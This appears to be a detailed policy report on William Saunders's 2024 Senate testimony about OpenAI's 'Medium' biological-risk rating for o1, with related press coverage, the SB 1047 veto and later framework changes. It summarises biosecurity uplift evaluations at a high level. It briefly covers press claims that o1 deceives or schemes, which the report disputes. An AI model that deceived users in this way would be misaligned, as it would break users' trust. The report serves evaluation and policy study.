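| Richard Blumenthal | Cuts to safety teams, OpenAI's internal safeguards, departures from OpenAI, whistleblowers, staff incentives, election interference, child sexual abuse images, open-source models, innovation, the arrival of human-level AI |
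| Josh Hawley | Altman's statements about safety, whether OpenAI did enough to protect the public, competition with China |
| Dick Durbin | Whether the government has the expertise to regulate AI |
| John Kennedy | Labels for AI-generated content, licences for AI companies, legal liability |
| Amy Klobuchar | Payment for journalism that developers use to train AI, deepfakes in elections |
| Alex Padilla | The US AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the effect of training data on models |
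| Marsha Blackburn | Online privacy, Meta's use of public posts to train AI, AI systems that act on their own |

Several of these questions were closely related to the o1 finding. Hawley read out a statement Altman had made to the subcommittee in 2023, that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing it, and asked whether it was accurate. The question could have led to a discussion of o1, which had come out five days earlier, but he put it to Toner, who had left OpenAI's board the previous November. She replied that one could fairly describe the company's activities that way, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast its research advanced, and that she would have serious concerns if the company's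 most aggressive predictions were right.

Padilla asked about government testing. The US AI Safety Institute had recently announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details. Mitchell said independent tests could help hold companies to their claims about how well their technology works. Toner expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed. Padilla did not ask Toner, Mitchell or Saunders what anyone had found in o1.

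Blackburn spoke shortly after Saunders's answer about novices and biological weapons. She addressed him by name and said she was taking up his point, but went on to say that Congress needed to pass an online privacy law before it dealt with AI. She then asked Toner about Meta's plan to train its models on British users' posts.

Saunders had few chances to return to o1. He gave five answers, all to questions from Blumenthal about Leike's departure, whistleblowing, incentives, innovation and the timing of human-level AI. Blumenthal's opening remarks had mentioned cyberwar and nuclear war in connection with AGI, but not biological weapons. Near the end, Blumenthal compared AI to research that makes viruses more dangerous to learn how to fight them. He used the comparison to argue that people other than a technology's creators should set limits on it, and did not say that AI might help someone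 make a virus.

*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists bioweapons among the concerns that lawmakers expressed in their questions. In the transcript, Saunders raised that concern, not the lawmakers, and the post probably merged what the witnesses and senators had said. The post does not mention o1. The author's main lesson from the hearing repeats, almost word for word, Saunders's request for third-party testing before and after deployment.

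Nobody at the hearing responded to Saunders's description of o1, either to test it or to ask him where it came from. The senators' silence does not prove that they ignored the finding. Each had only a few minutes, several had their own bills to discuss, and Blackburn remarked that members were running between hearings. Their staff could also have read Saunders's statement or OpenAI's card and followed it up later.

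### The official record

The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing links to the committee's own video. Häggström says the recording lasts 2 hours and 13 minutes. The video is more reliable wherever the transcript looks doubtful. This matters more for Saunders's unscripted answer about high-risk models than for his sentence about o1, where the transcript and his written text agree.

Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021), an earlier hearing of the same subcommittee, links to written answers from the Facebook and YouTube witnesses but has none from the Twitter witness. In August 2026, the page for Saunders's hearing had only the four witnesses' statements. There may have been no written questions, or the committee may not have posted the answers.

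No official printed record of the hearing of 17 September 2024 appears to exist, though one would normally settle the point. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) is the printed record of a hearing the subcommittee held a year earlier, and it includes written answers from three witnesses. Delay alone does not explain the gap, because the committee's *How Bump Stocks and Other Conversion Devices Are Amplifying the Gun Violence Epidemic* (2024) covers a later hearing, held on 13 November 2024, and also includes answers to written questions. No written question to Saunders about o1, or reply from him, has surfaced.

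## How accurately the testimony conveyed the rating

Saunders told the senators correctly what OpenAI had found o1 could do. His words about helping experts plan to reproduce a known threat are so close to OpenAI's that he almost certainly took them from the system card. But he left out the parts of OpenAI's summary that would have shown a senator how serious the finding was. He also called o1 "the first system" to show such signs, which is true of OpenAI's ratings but doubtful for the industry. He was wrong to say that the new system had won a gold medal in a programming contest.

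### Clause by clause

The table sets Saunders's sentence beside the September card, mainly the three-sentence summary that OpenAI put at the head of its biological results.

| Saunders | OpenAI's card | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI's new AI system" | o1-preview and o1-mini, both with the same score | Close, though OpenAI rated two models and had not yet released the full o1 |
| "is the first system" | No such statement | Saunders's addition |
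| "to show steps towards biological weapons risk" | The ability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments" | Fair paraphrase |
| "as it is capable of helping experts" | The models "can help experts" | Same meaning |
| "in planning to reproduce a known biological threat" | "with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" | Almost word for word |
| Not mentioned | The score is Medium | Omitted |
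| Not mentioned | OpenAI can release models that score Medium or below after mitigation | Omitted |
| Not mentioned | "this risk is limited", because such experts already know a lot | Omitted |
| Not mentioned | The models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats" | Omitted |

Saunders kept the words "experts" and "known", which separate Medium from High on OpenAI's scale, but only someone who knew the scale could have worked out the rating from them.

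The phrase "steps towards biological weapons risk" is Saunders's own, but it is a reasonable paraphrase of "leading indicator", since both concern what later models might do. His version is slightly firmer because he dropped OpenAI's "may". It is also milder in one respect, because OpenAI said there was already a limited risk, while "steps towards" a risk, read literally, implies that the risk does not yet exist. His change from "threat" to "weapons" makes little difference, because OpenAI's questions had covered the whole process up to the release of a biological agent.

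His next sentence may have had more effect on how listeners understood the finding. He said that without rigorous testing, developers might miss "this kind of dangerous capability". People who test AI models use "dangerous capability" as the name of a category, as OpenAI does in the card when it lists what it evaluates. A senator who did not know the term would more likely have taken it as a judgment of how dangerous o1 was.

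Saunders did not mention that the biologists had judged versions of the models without safety training. It would be unfair to blame him, because OpenAI's summary also omits this and attributes the ability to o1-preview and o1-mini in general. Still, a senator might have supposed that any biologist with a ChatGPT account could get the same help, even though the versions with safety training consistently refused to answer at some stages.

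### Was o1 "the first system"?

If Saunders meant that the o1 models were the first that OpenAI had rated Medium for biological risk, he was right, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low in August.

His sentence sounds broader than that, however, because "the first system" suggests the first from any developer. OpenAI had not claimed this, and its biological tests could not have supported it, because they compared the o1 models only with human experts and OpenAI's own earlier models. There was also no common scale for ranking different companies' systems.

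The subcommittee had also heard something very similar nearly fourteen months earlier, on 25 July 2023, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists on whether AI could supply knowledge that biological weapons require and that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and called this "the first, nascent signs of risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he said "danger" instead of "risk" when he spoke.

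"First, nascent signs of risk" and "steps towards biological weapons risk" mean much the same thing. If Amodei was right, o1 was not the first system to show such signs. Four of the seven senators who questioned Saunders's panel (Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn) had attended the earlier hearing, but none mentioned it.

Amodei told the senators that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards. Bartz (2023) reported for Reuters, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, that Amodei considered AI not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon and called this a "medium-term" risk.

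His evidence is hard to compare with OpenAI's because he described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail", with no scores and no account of the tests. He offered senators a private briefing if they wanted more. OpenAI's Medium rating requires "meaningfully improved assistance" for experts, and a model that filled in some steps unreliably might not have earned it. So his testimony does not show that an earlier model would have matched o1, though it means a leading developer had already told the same subcommittee that its research had found early signs of the same danger.

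OpenAI had published relevant evidence in January 2024. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an experiment on GPT-4, an older large language model (LLM) than GPT-4o. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly.

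Each participant had up to five hours for five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. One task was to write out a method for making infectious Ebola virus, including how to get the equipment and materials. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts with the internet alone, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. GPT-4 did not make either group faster, and hardly anyone in any group proposed a novel method.

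OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" but warned that, with only 100 participants, the experiment could detect only very large effects. It had chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, and on almost every task more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". OpenAI notes that another 2024 study, by Mouton and colleagues, found that language models did not yet improve access to such information. It suggests that differences in study design may explain the different conclusions.

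The January study makes the phrase "the first system" harder to defend, even if only OpenAI's models are counted. Eight months before the hearing, the company had thought it possible that GPT-4 helped experts with known threats, which is the kind of help Saunders described. The experiment also measured that help more directly than the o1 tests did, because it compared the scores of people with and without the model. OpenAI had called the GPT-4 result inconclusive, but it was confident enough in the o1 evidence to give a Medium rating.

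Saunders would have been correct to call o1 "the first system that OpenAI has rated as showing" this ability. He instead called it "the first system" to show the ability, which neither he nor OpenAI could have proved, and Amodei's testimony gives some reason to think it was false.

### What the senators did not hear

The most important omission was OpenAI's statement that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. Saunders implied this limit by saying "experts" but did not state it. A listener could even have concluded the opposite, that a system good enough to help an expert must help a beginner far more.

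This is a large difference for a legislator. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and they already have other ways of getting information. Amodei had warned that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large attack. A senator who remembered that warning could easily have understood Saunders's sentence to mean that this was now happening, when OpenAI had said that it was not.

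By leaving out OpenAI's statement about non-experts, Saunders accidentally avoided reassuring the senators too much. OpenAI's tests did not justify such a firm assurance, as Righetti later argued. Saunders could have included the statement without overly reassuring the senators by attributing it to OpenAI.

Saunders also left out OpenAI's judgement that the risk was "limited". Without that word, people can't tell how large the "biological weapons risk" is, and most would probably assume it is large. OpenAI called the risk limited because the people concerned already have the expertise. That reason was useful too, because it implies that the thing to watch for is a model that helps people who don't.

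The rating describes how much a model helps and whom it helps, but a senator who heard only that o1 was "Medium" for biological threats might have imagined a moderate chance of an attack. The senators would have learned more from hearing that o1 was one level below the point at which OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before release. They might then have asked who had chosen the rating and how close o1 had come to High.

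Saunders did not mention that OpenAI's policy allowed it to release o1, and this omission could have misled listeners about the company's conduct. Soon after describing o1's abilities, he said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Someone hearing both statements might have concluded that the company had found a danger and launched the product in violation of its own policy. Mentioning the rule might have helped his argument for outside testing, though, because it would have shown that a private company had decided for itself that a model able to help experts plan to reproduce a biological threat was safe enough to sell.

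Apart from the release rule, which a senator could have found either reassuring or troubling, most of the information Saunders left out would have made o1 sound less dangerous. The order of his sentences also tended to exaggerate the danger, because he warned about AGI and "novel biological weapons" just before he turned to o1. A senator who assumed that his next sentence was also about novel weapons would have placed o1 at least one level above its actual rating.

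Saunders did say "known", but only at the end of a long spoken sentence. He could have described o1 first, as a system that existed, and then AGI, as something that might follow. That order would have kept the connection he wanted to make and distinguished the two dangers more clearly.

### The case for his wording

Saunders's opening statement runs to about 700 words, most of them on subjects other than the biological finding. OpenAI's summary of that finding is more than 70 words long, so reading it out would have taken up about a tenth of the statement. Saunders described the finding in 30 words, including the qualifiers "experts" and "known", which someone trying to frighten the senators would have been unlikely to use.

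Saunders's later answer to Blumenthal also counts in his favour. He placed help for novices at the High level, which was consistent with the system card's lower rating for o1, and nothing in the transcript suggests that he wanted the senators to believe o1 could already help novices.

These points are a better defense of Saunders's honesty than of his sentence. The later answer did not mention o1, so a senator could easily have missed the connection. The time limit also does not explain why the written statement, which included an open letter, did not have another sentence or two on what OpenAI had found.

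### The programming gold medal

Saunders's most inaccurate statement about o1 concerned its performance in a contest, not biology. As an example of rapid progress, he said that OpenAI's new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" in a contest he had trained for at school. He did not name the contest, but his description fits the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school pupils, and OpenAI had just published results from it.

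The contest results appear in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the same day as the system card. OpenAI entered a system in the 2024 contest under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. According to the news site The Decoder, it narrowly missed a bronze medal. It reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem.

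OpenAI's later paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains the method and adds a result for o3, the successor to o1. The contest was worth 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised version of o1, in the contest | 50 | 213 | No medal |
| The same system with a relaxed limit | 10,000 | 362.14 | Just above the gold threshold |
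| o3, tested later on the same problems | 50 | 395.64 | Above the gold threshold |

The submission limit matters because contestants keep their best score on each part of a problem from all their attempts. OpenAI's system wrote thousands of candidate programs and then had to pick 50 to submit. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs and ranked the groups by how likely they seemed to be correct. With 10,000 submissions, it no longer had to choose, because only the best score on each part counted. Together, the two scores show that the system had written some very good solutions but often could not identify them.

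The system in the contest was a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further in programming, and it was not among the models OpenAI released that week. In OpenAI's simulations of programming contests on the website Codeforces, this version did better than 93 per cent of competitors, while o1-preview did better than 62 per cent.

The "failing to qualify" part of the claim is also hard to trace. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any attempt to qualify an earlier model for the IOI. Saunders may have been thinking of GPT-4o's Codeforces result, which was in the 11th percentile.

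Saunders could accurately have said that a specially trained model related to o1 could reach a gold-medal score if it had far more attempts than a human contestant. His claim about what OpenAI's systems could do soon became true. By February 2025 the company had reported the o3 score, and later that year its general-purpose models reached gold level in the new contest with the usual 50 submissions. His broader point about the speed of progress has therefore proved more accurate than the example he gave for it.

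Saunders took both claims about o1 from material that OpenAI published on 12 September, and shortened them. His version of the biological finding left out context but was still true, while his version of the programming result left out the condition on which it depended. That mistake may have affected how the senators heard the biological claim, which came less than a minute later. A system that had just won an international gold medal would have seemed more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than one that had finished in the middle of the field.

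### A public finding from a former insider

Saunders disclosed nothing about o1's biological abilities that OpenAI had not already published in the system card. He did not claim otherwise, but he did not name his source, and Blumenthal had introduced the witnesses as insiders. Shortly afterwards, Saunders described security weaknesses that he had known about as an employee. A senator could easily have taken his statement about o1 for inside information too.

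Saunders was repeating OpenAI's conclusion that o1 could help experts and had no tests of his own. His testimony is therefore not independent confirmation of that conclusion, and any weakness in OpenAI's evidence also weakens his claim.

Naming OpenAI as the source would have strengthened Saunders's case, because the senators might have discounted a warning from someone who had resigned in protest, while OpenAI had a commercial reason not to exaggerate the dangers of its own product. He could have included the source, the rating and its limits in one sentence less than twice as long as the one he read out: "OpenAI rates its new o1 models Medium for biological threats, the second of four levels and the highest it will release, because they can help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, which it calls a limited risk but possibly an early sign of more, though it says they don't enable non-experts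 to create one."

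## How the press and the SB 1047 debate used the rating in September 2024

News sites took the "Medium" rating from OpenAI's system card and reported it before Saunders testified, and the hearing did little to spread it. One site linked the rating to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days after the hearing and did not mention o1 or the hearing in his reasons.

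### Reports before the hearing

The Financial Times covered the rating before the hearing, and other outlets repeated its account. According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, the Financial Times reported that the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. Benzinga added that "medium risk" was the highest level OpenAI had ever given a model.

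That was true but sounds more dramatic than it was. OpenAI's scale was only nine months old, and its rules barred the release of any model that scored above Medium after mitigation. GPT-4o had already scored Medium in August, for persuasion, so only the Medium score for CBRN was new.

The Indian news site Firstpost published *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) on 16 September, the day before the hearing. The headline also gives the "medium risk" rating and presents the whole claim as an admission by OpenAI, but OpenAI had not admitted this. Read literally, the headline describes a model that makes weapons by itself, which would be Critical on OpenAI's scale, two levels above Medium.

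The headline alone was badly misleading, but the full article gives a fair idea of the rating. It says the models enable experts to develop bioweapons more effectively, though it leaves out that OpenAI was talking about known threats and that the company had ruled out help for non-experts. It also reports that OpenAI considered the model safe to deploy under its own policies, which Saunders did not tell the senators. It paraphrases Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company was being cautious and that o1 had done better on safety than earlier models.

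Other outlets focused more on whether o1 could deceive people. DailyAI published *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a “medium” danger level* (2024) on the same day as Firstpost's article. In Futurism's *Scheming AI*, Tangermann cited the news site Vox and wrote that OpenAI had rated o1 "medium risk" in a variety of areas, including persuasion. He took this to mean that the model could use its reasoning to deceive users. But OpenAI's persuasion score does not measure deception, and GPT-4o had received the same score without o1's reasoning abilities. OpenAI rated o1 Medium in only two of the four areas, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

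Among these outlets, The Decoder reported the biological finding most accurately, in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. The article gives the risk level, says that the models can help experts plan to replicate known threats, and explains why OpenAI did not rate the risk higher. Singh, an academic at the University of Warwick, also kept all the qualifiers in *What are the risks of OpenAI’s new ‘reasoning’ AI model?* by quoting the card directly. She criticized the release without exaggerating the finding, arguing that it was "misguided" to release such systems without proper scrutiny.

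Nearly all of these outlets wrote "medium risk" or something close to it, which means little to a reader without OpenAI's definition. Sherwood News did explain, under the subheading "Medium is the new Low", that OpenAI grades four kinds of risk from Low to Critical.

### Reports of the hearing

The Decoder also covered the testimony, in *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. The article did not give the rating, though The Decoder's earlier report on the card had put it in the headline. Like Saunders, it kept the words "experts" and "known". It mentioned a Washington Post report that OpenAI had completed GPT-4o's safety tests in just one week, and OpenAI's reply that it had taken "no shortcuts", but not that OpenAI had tested o1 for the ability Saunders described.

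TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* mentions o1 as an example of rapid progress and, separately, Saunders's warning that AGI could help create novel biological weapons. It does not mention that anyone had found a biological risk in o1, which was already on sale.

The news site Decrypt made the opposite mistake and wrote that the model could help reproduce "known—and new" threats. Saunders had mentioned only "known" threats when discussing o1. Decrypt most likely merged his sentence about o1 with his previous sentence, which was about AGI and novel weapons.

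The table compares how the main reports worded the finding.

| Report | Subject | Level given | Who gets help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzinga | System card | "Medium risk" | Experts | Creating bioweapons |
| Firstpost, headline | System card | "Medium risk" | Nobody, since the model does it | Creating bioweapons |
| Firstpost, article | System card | "Medium risk" | Experts | Developing bioweapons |
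| The Decoder | System card | "Medium risk" | Experts | Planning to replicate known threats |
| Singh | System card | "Medium risk" | Experts | Planning to reproduce a known threat |
| The Decoder | Hearing | None | Experts | Planning to reproduce a known threat |
| TechTarget | Hearing | None | Finding not reported | Finding not reported |

Every article that reported the finding kept the word "experts", and only Firstpost's headline omitted it. The press omitted "known" more often. Without that word, "helps experts create bioweapons" could describe either a Medium or a High rating.

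The "Medium" label almost certainly reached the public through the system card and the press. Saunders never used it, so reporters could not have got it from him, and neither The Decoder nor TechTarget added it to their accounts of his testimony. The hearing may still have drawn attention to the finding among people who do not read technology news, but nobody seems to have measured that. Some later accounts have Saunders reporting a "Medium" rating to the Senate, perhaps because people who had read about the rating that weekend connected it with what he said on Tuesday.

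### SB 1047 and Bengio's argument

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to California's attorney general. If a model under a developer's control harmed people or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have held the developer liable. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut such models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development.

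The state Assembly passed the bill in late August by 41 votes to 9, as Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg. When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September, the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. The rating came too late to affect the bill's wording or any legislator's vote, but it could still influence Newsom.

Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had backed the bill well before the o1 rating gave him a new argument for it. In a letter of 7 August, Bengio and Hinton (2024) called it "an important and reasonable first step". A week later, in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) defended it against criticism from the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, calling it "light touch" and measured.

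Firstpost reported that Bengio saw o1's risks as a reason for urgent regulation, and that he and others expected the danger to grow as models approached AGI unless there were strong safety measures. The site then presented SB 1047 as a response, because the bill would require developers to reduce the risk that people would use their models to make bioweapons.

The rating was good evidence for part of this case. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, so it had no reason to help the bill's supporters by overstating a danger in its own product. OpenAI's CBRN score had also gone up a level in five weeks. But the argument is much stronger when applied to the next model than to o1, which was a poor example of the catastrophe the bill was meant to prevent. OpenAI called o1's risk "limited" and said it applied only to people who already had the expertise.

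An opponent of the bill could also have pointed out that OpenAI had tested o1 and published the result even though no law required it to. Saunders had already answered that objection in August.

### What Saunders had said about the bill

On 22 August, three weeks before o1 came out, Saunders and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the California legislature in support of SB 1047. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI opposed the bill.

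They argued that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill differed mainly in that it would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises, and hold them accountable if they were not. On this view, a voluntary system card is welcome, but a law is still needed because the company can stop publishing whenever it likes.

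The two men also valued the bill's protection for employees who warned the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. They dismissed the fear that AI companies would leave California, noting that the bill would apply to anyone doing business there. They wrote that OpenAI had similarly warned it might leave Europe over its AI law, but had not left.

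The letter already named "assisting in the creation of biological weapons" as something future systems might do, and Saunders used almost the same words about AGI in the Senate four weeks later. His concern about biological weapons therefore predated the o1 rating, which gave him a current example. In August he and Kokotajlo had written that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", which is consistent with his later description of o1 as showing only "steps towards" the risk.

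Saunders did not mention SB 1047 at the hearing, although Newsom had yet to decide on it. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Blumenthal asked the whole panel about "the California law", but he meant the election deepfake legislation that Harris had worked on, and only Harris replied. Saunders endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's proposed federal framework, a natural choice in front of the two senators who had written it. The hearing would also have been an obvious place to repeat what he and Kokotajlo had told California's leaders, that they could not wait for Congress to act.

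### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous or more so, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

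He did not reject the idea behind it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. (California's next major attempt was SB 53.)

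Newsom did not mention o1, OpenAI, Saunders, the Senate hearing or biological weapons in his veto message. He or his staff may have known about the rating, which had been public for 17 days, but nothing in the message suggests that it affected his decision.

The rating would have been relevant to Governor Newsom's reasoning for vetoing SB 1047. He framed the debate as a choice between regulating models by the cost and computing power needed to build them and regulating them by their actual risks. OpenAI's rating was an attempt to assess actual risk, since it depended on what o1 could do. OpenAI had also given the smaller o1-mini the same Medium rating as o1-preview, which lends a little support to his point that size is an unreliable guide to danger. Supporters of the bill could have replied that the rating was the kind of empirical evidence he wanted, and that the state had it only because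 OpenAI had chosen to publish it.

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" and said that "we are all less safe as a result", while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an opponent of the bill, celebrated. Both reactions appear in *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. In the next item, on o1, the Center explained that a Medium rating did not trigger OpenAI's procedural safety commitments, but thought it was a sign that a High rating, especially for CBRN, "may not be far off". That would have been a strong argument for the bill, but the newsletter did not connect the two stories.

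## What happened to the Medium rating after the hearing

OpenAI gave several more models a Medium biological rating, including the full o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, and abolished the level in April 2025. On 17 July 2025, ten months after the hearing, it announced that it was treating a model as High for the first time, as a precaution and without proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. A laboratory trial of novices that summer found no clear benefit from the AI models of the time. The table lists some of the company's ratings.

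| Date | Model | OpenAI's biological rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium |
| December 2024 | o1 | Medium |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Meets the High threshold |

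### The full o1 model

OpenAI published a new system card with the full o1 on 5 December 2024 and again rated the model Medium for CBRN, both before and after mitigation. OpenAI hardly changed its summary of the biological results, and still described the model's ability as a possible "leading indicator". The supporting evidence was much better than in September, because OpenAI had added harder tests and more human scores.

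| Addition in December | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio, some with images | Not given | o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA's 108 questions, rewritten so that models had to supply the answer | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 57% | All models scored below both |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on faulty laboratory protocols | Average expert 38.4% | o1-preview 36%, o1 33–34% |
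| Human scores for the existing tacit-knowledge set | Median expert 57%, expert consensus 80% | All models scored between the two |
| 50 open-ended questions drawn from experts' own laboratory problems | Not given | o1 models at least 11 points above GPT-4o |
| 34 scenarios on designing new chemical or biological weapons | Not applicable | Experts rated 22 Medium and 12 Low |

The rewritten ProtocolQA matters most for the argument about September's rating. When the test listed possible answers, the released o1-preview scored 81 per cent, about as well as experts. Without the list, o1-preview and o1 both did worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. That is much closer to the clear failure that Righetti had wanted to see before anyone ruled out help for novices. The result therefore supports o1-preview's Medium rating too, though OpenAI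 published the result almost three months after releasing the model.

The new scores for the tacit-knowledge set suggest the opposite. Righetti had suspected that o1-preview's 69 per cent might already match the experts, and it was well above the median expert's 57 per cent. But GPT-4o had also beaten the median expert, and OpenAI had rated that model Low, so the test can't do much to separate Medium from High.

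In September, OpenAI had also paid little attention to the other route to a High rating, helping an expert to create a new threat. In December it asked specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, to try this with a version of o1 that had no safety training. They found that o1 could summarise published research on new threats effectively, but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing feasible ones.

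Two details of the December card are less reassuring. OpenAI no longer reported results for Cloning Scenarios, the one multiple-choice set on which o1-preview had clearly trailed the experts. It also gave the same counts as in September for the week-long trial with six biologists, but now attributed them to o1 without saying whether it had repeated the trial.

OpenAI assessed nuclear and radiological weapons separately. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with o1, and OpenAI rated the released model Low in this area, though it warned that the assessment used no classified information. The Medium rating for CBRN therefore reflected chemical and biological risks.

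### The end of the Medium level

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and again rated the CBRN risk Medium (OpenAI, 2025). It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta framework with a second version that has only two levels, High and Critical. It said it removed "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is consistent with Righetti's observation that a Medium rating had never committed OpenAI to anything. But the rating apparently did influence what OpenAI chose to do. The company wrote in the o1 card that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on CBRN and persuasion "given these risks recently rose to Medium", and it gave a similar reason in the o3-mini card.

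The new version also changed what the surviving levels mean:

- A model is now High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021.
- Helping an expert to create a new threat no longer makes a model High. It makes the model Critical if the threat is highly dangerous.
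- A model is also Critical if, connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.
- The CBRN category has become "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI still studies nuclear and radiological risks, but no longer sets levels for them.

OpenAI also changed its rule on release. Under the beta framework, which applied in 2024, it could release only models that scored Medium or below once their safeguards were in place. Under the policy in force in 2026, the level describes what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. It can release a High model if it concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

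Anyone who cites the Medium rating today should give its date and say that it belongs to the beta framework. OpenAI no longer has a level called Medium, so a sentence such as "OpenAI rates o1 as medium risk" is out of date. On the present scale, o1 and GPT-4o both fall below High, so the old rating does not correspond to the middle of the scale, and the distinction OpenAI drew between the two models in 2024 no longer exists. In the April framework, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, which included o1, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology without safeguards.

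### The first model treated as High

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. It still described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, but said such barriers were not absolute. In both o1 cards it had said flatly that creating a threat takes laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

The first of those models was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together push a model past that threshold.

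The published scores did not require this decision. ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA but, like o1, scored below the median expert. No model beat the expert consensus on the tacit-knowledge set, and ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors on the virology questions.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists who worked with the model were more impressed. Each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience, and might reduce days of research to minutes. They were more doubtful about beginners, who would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

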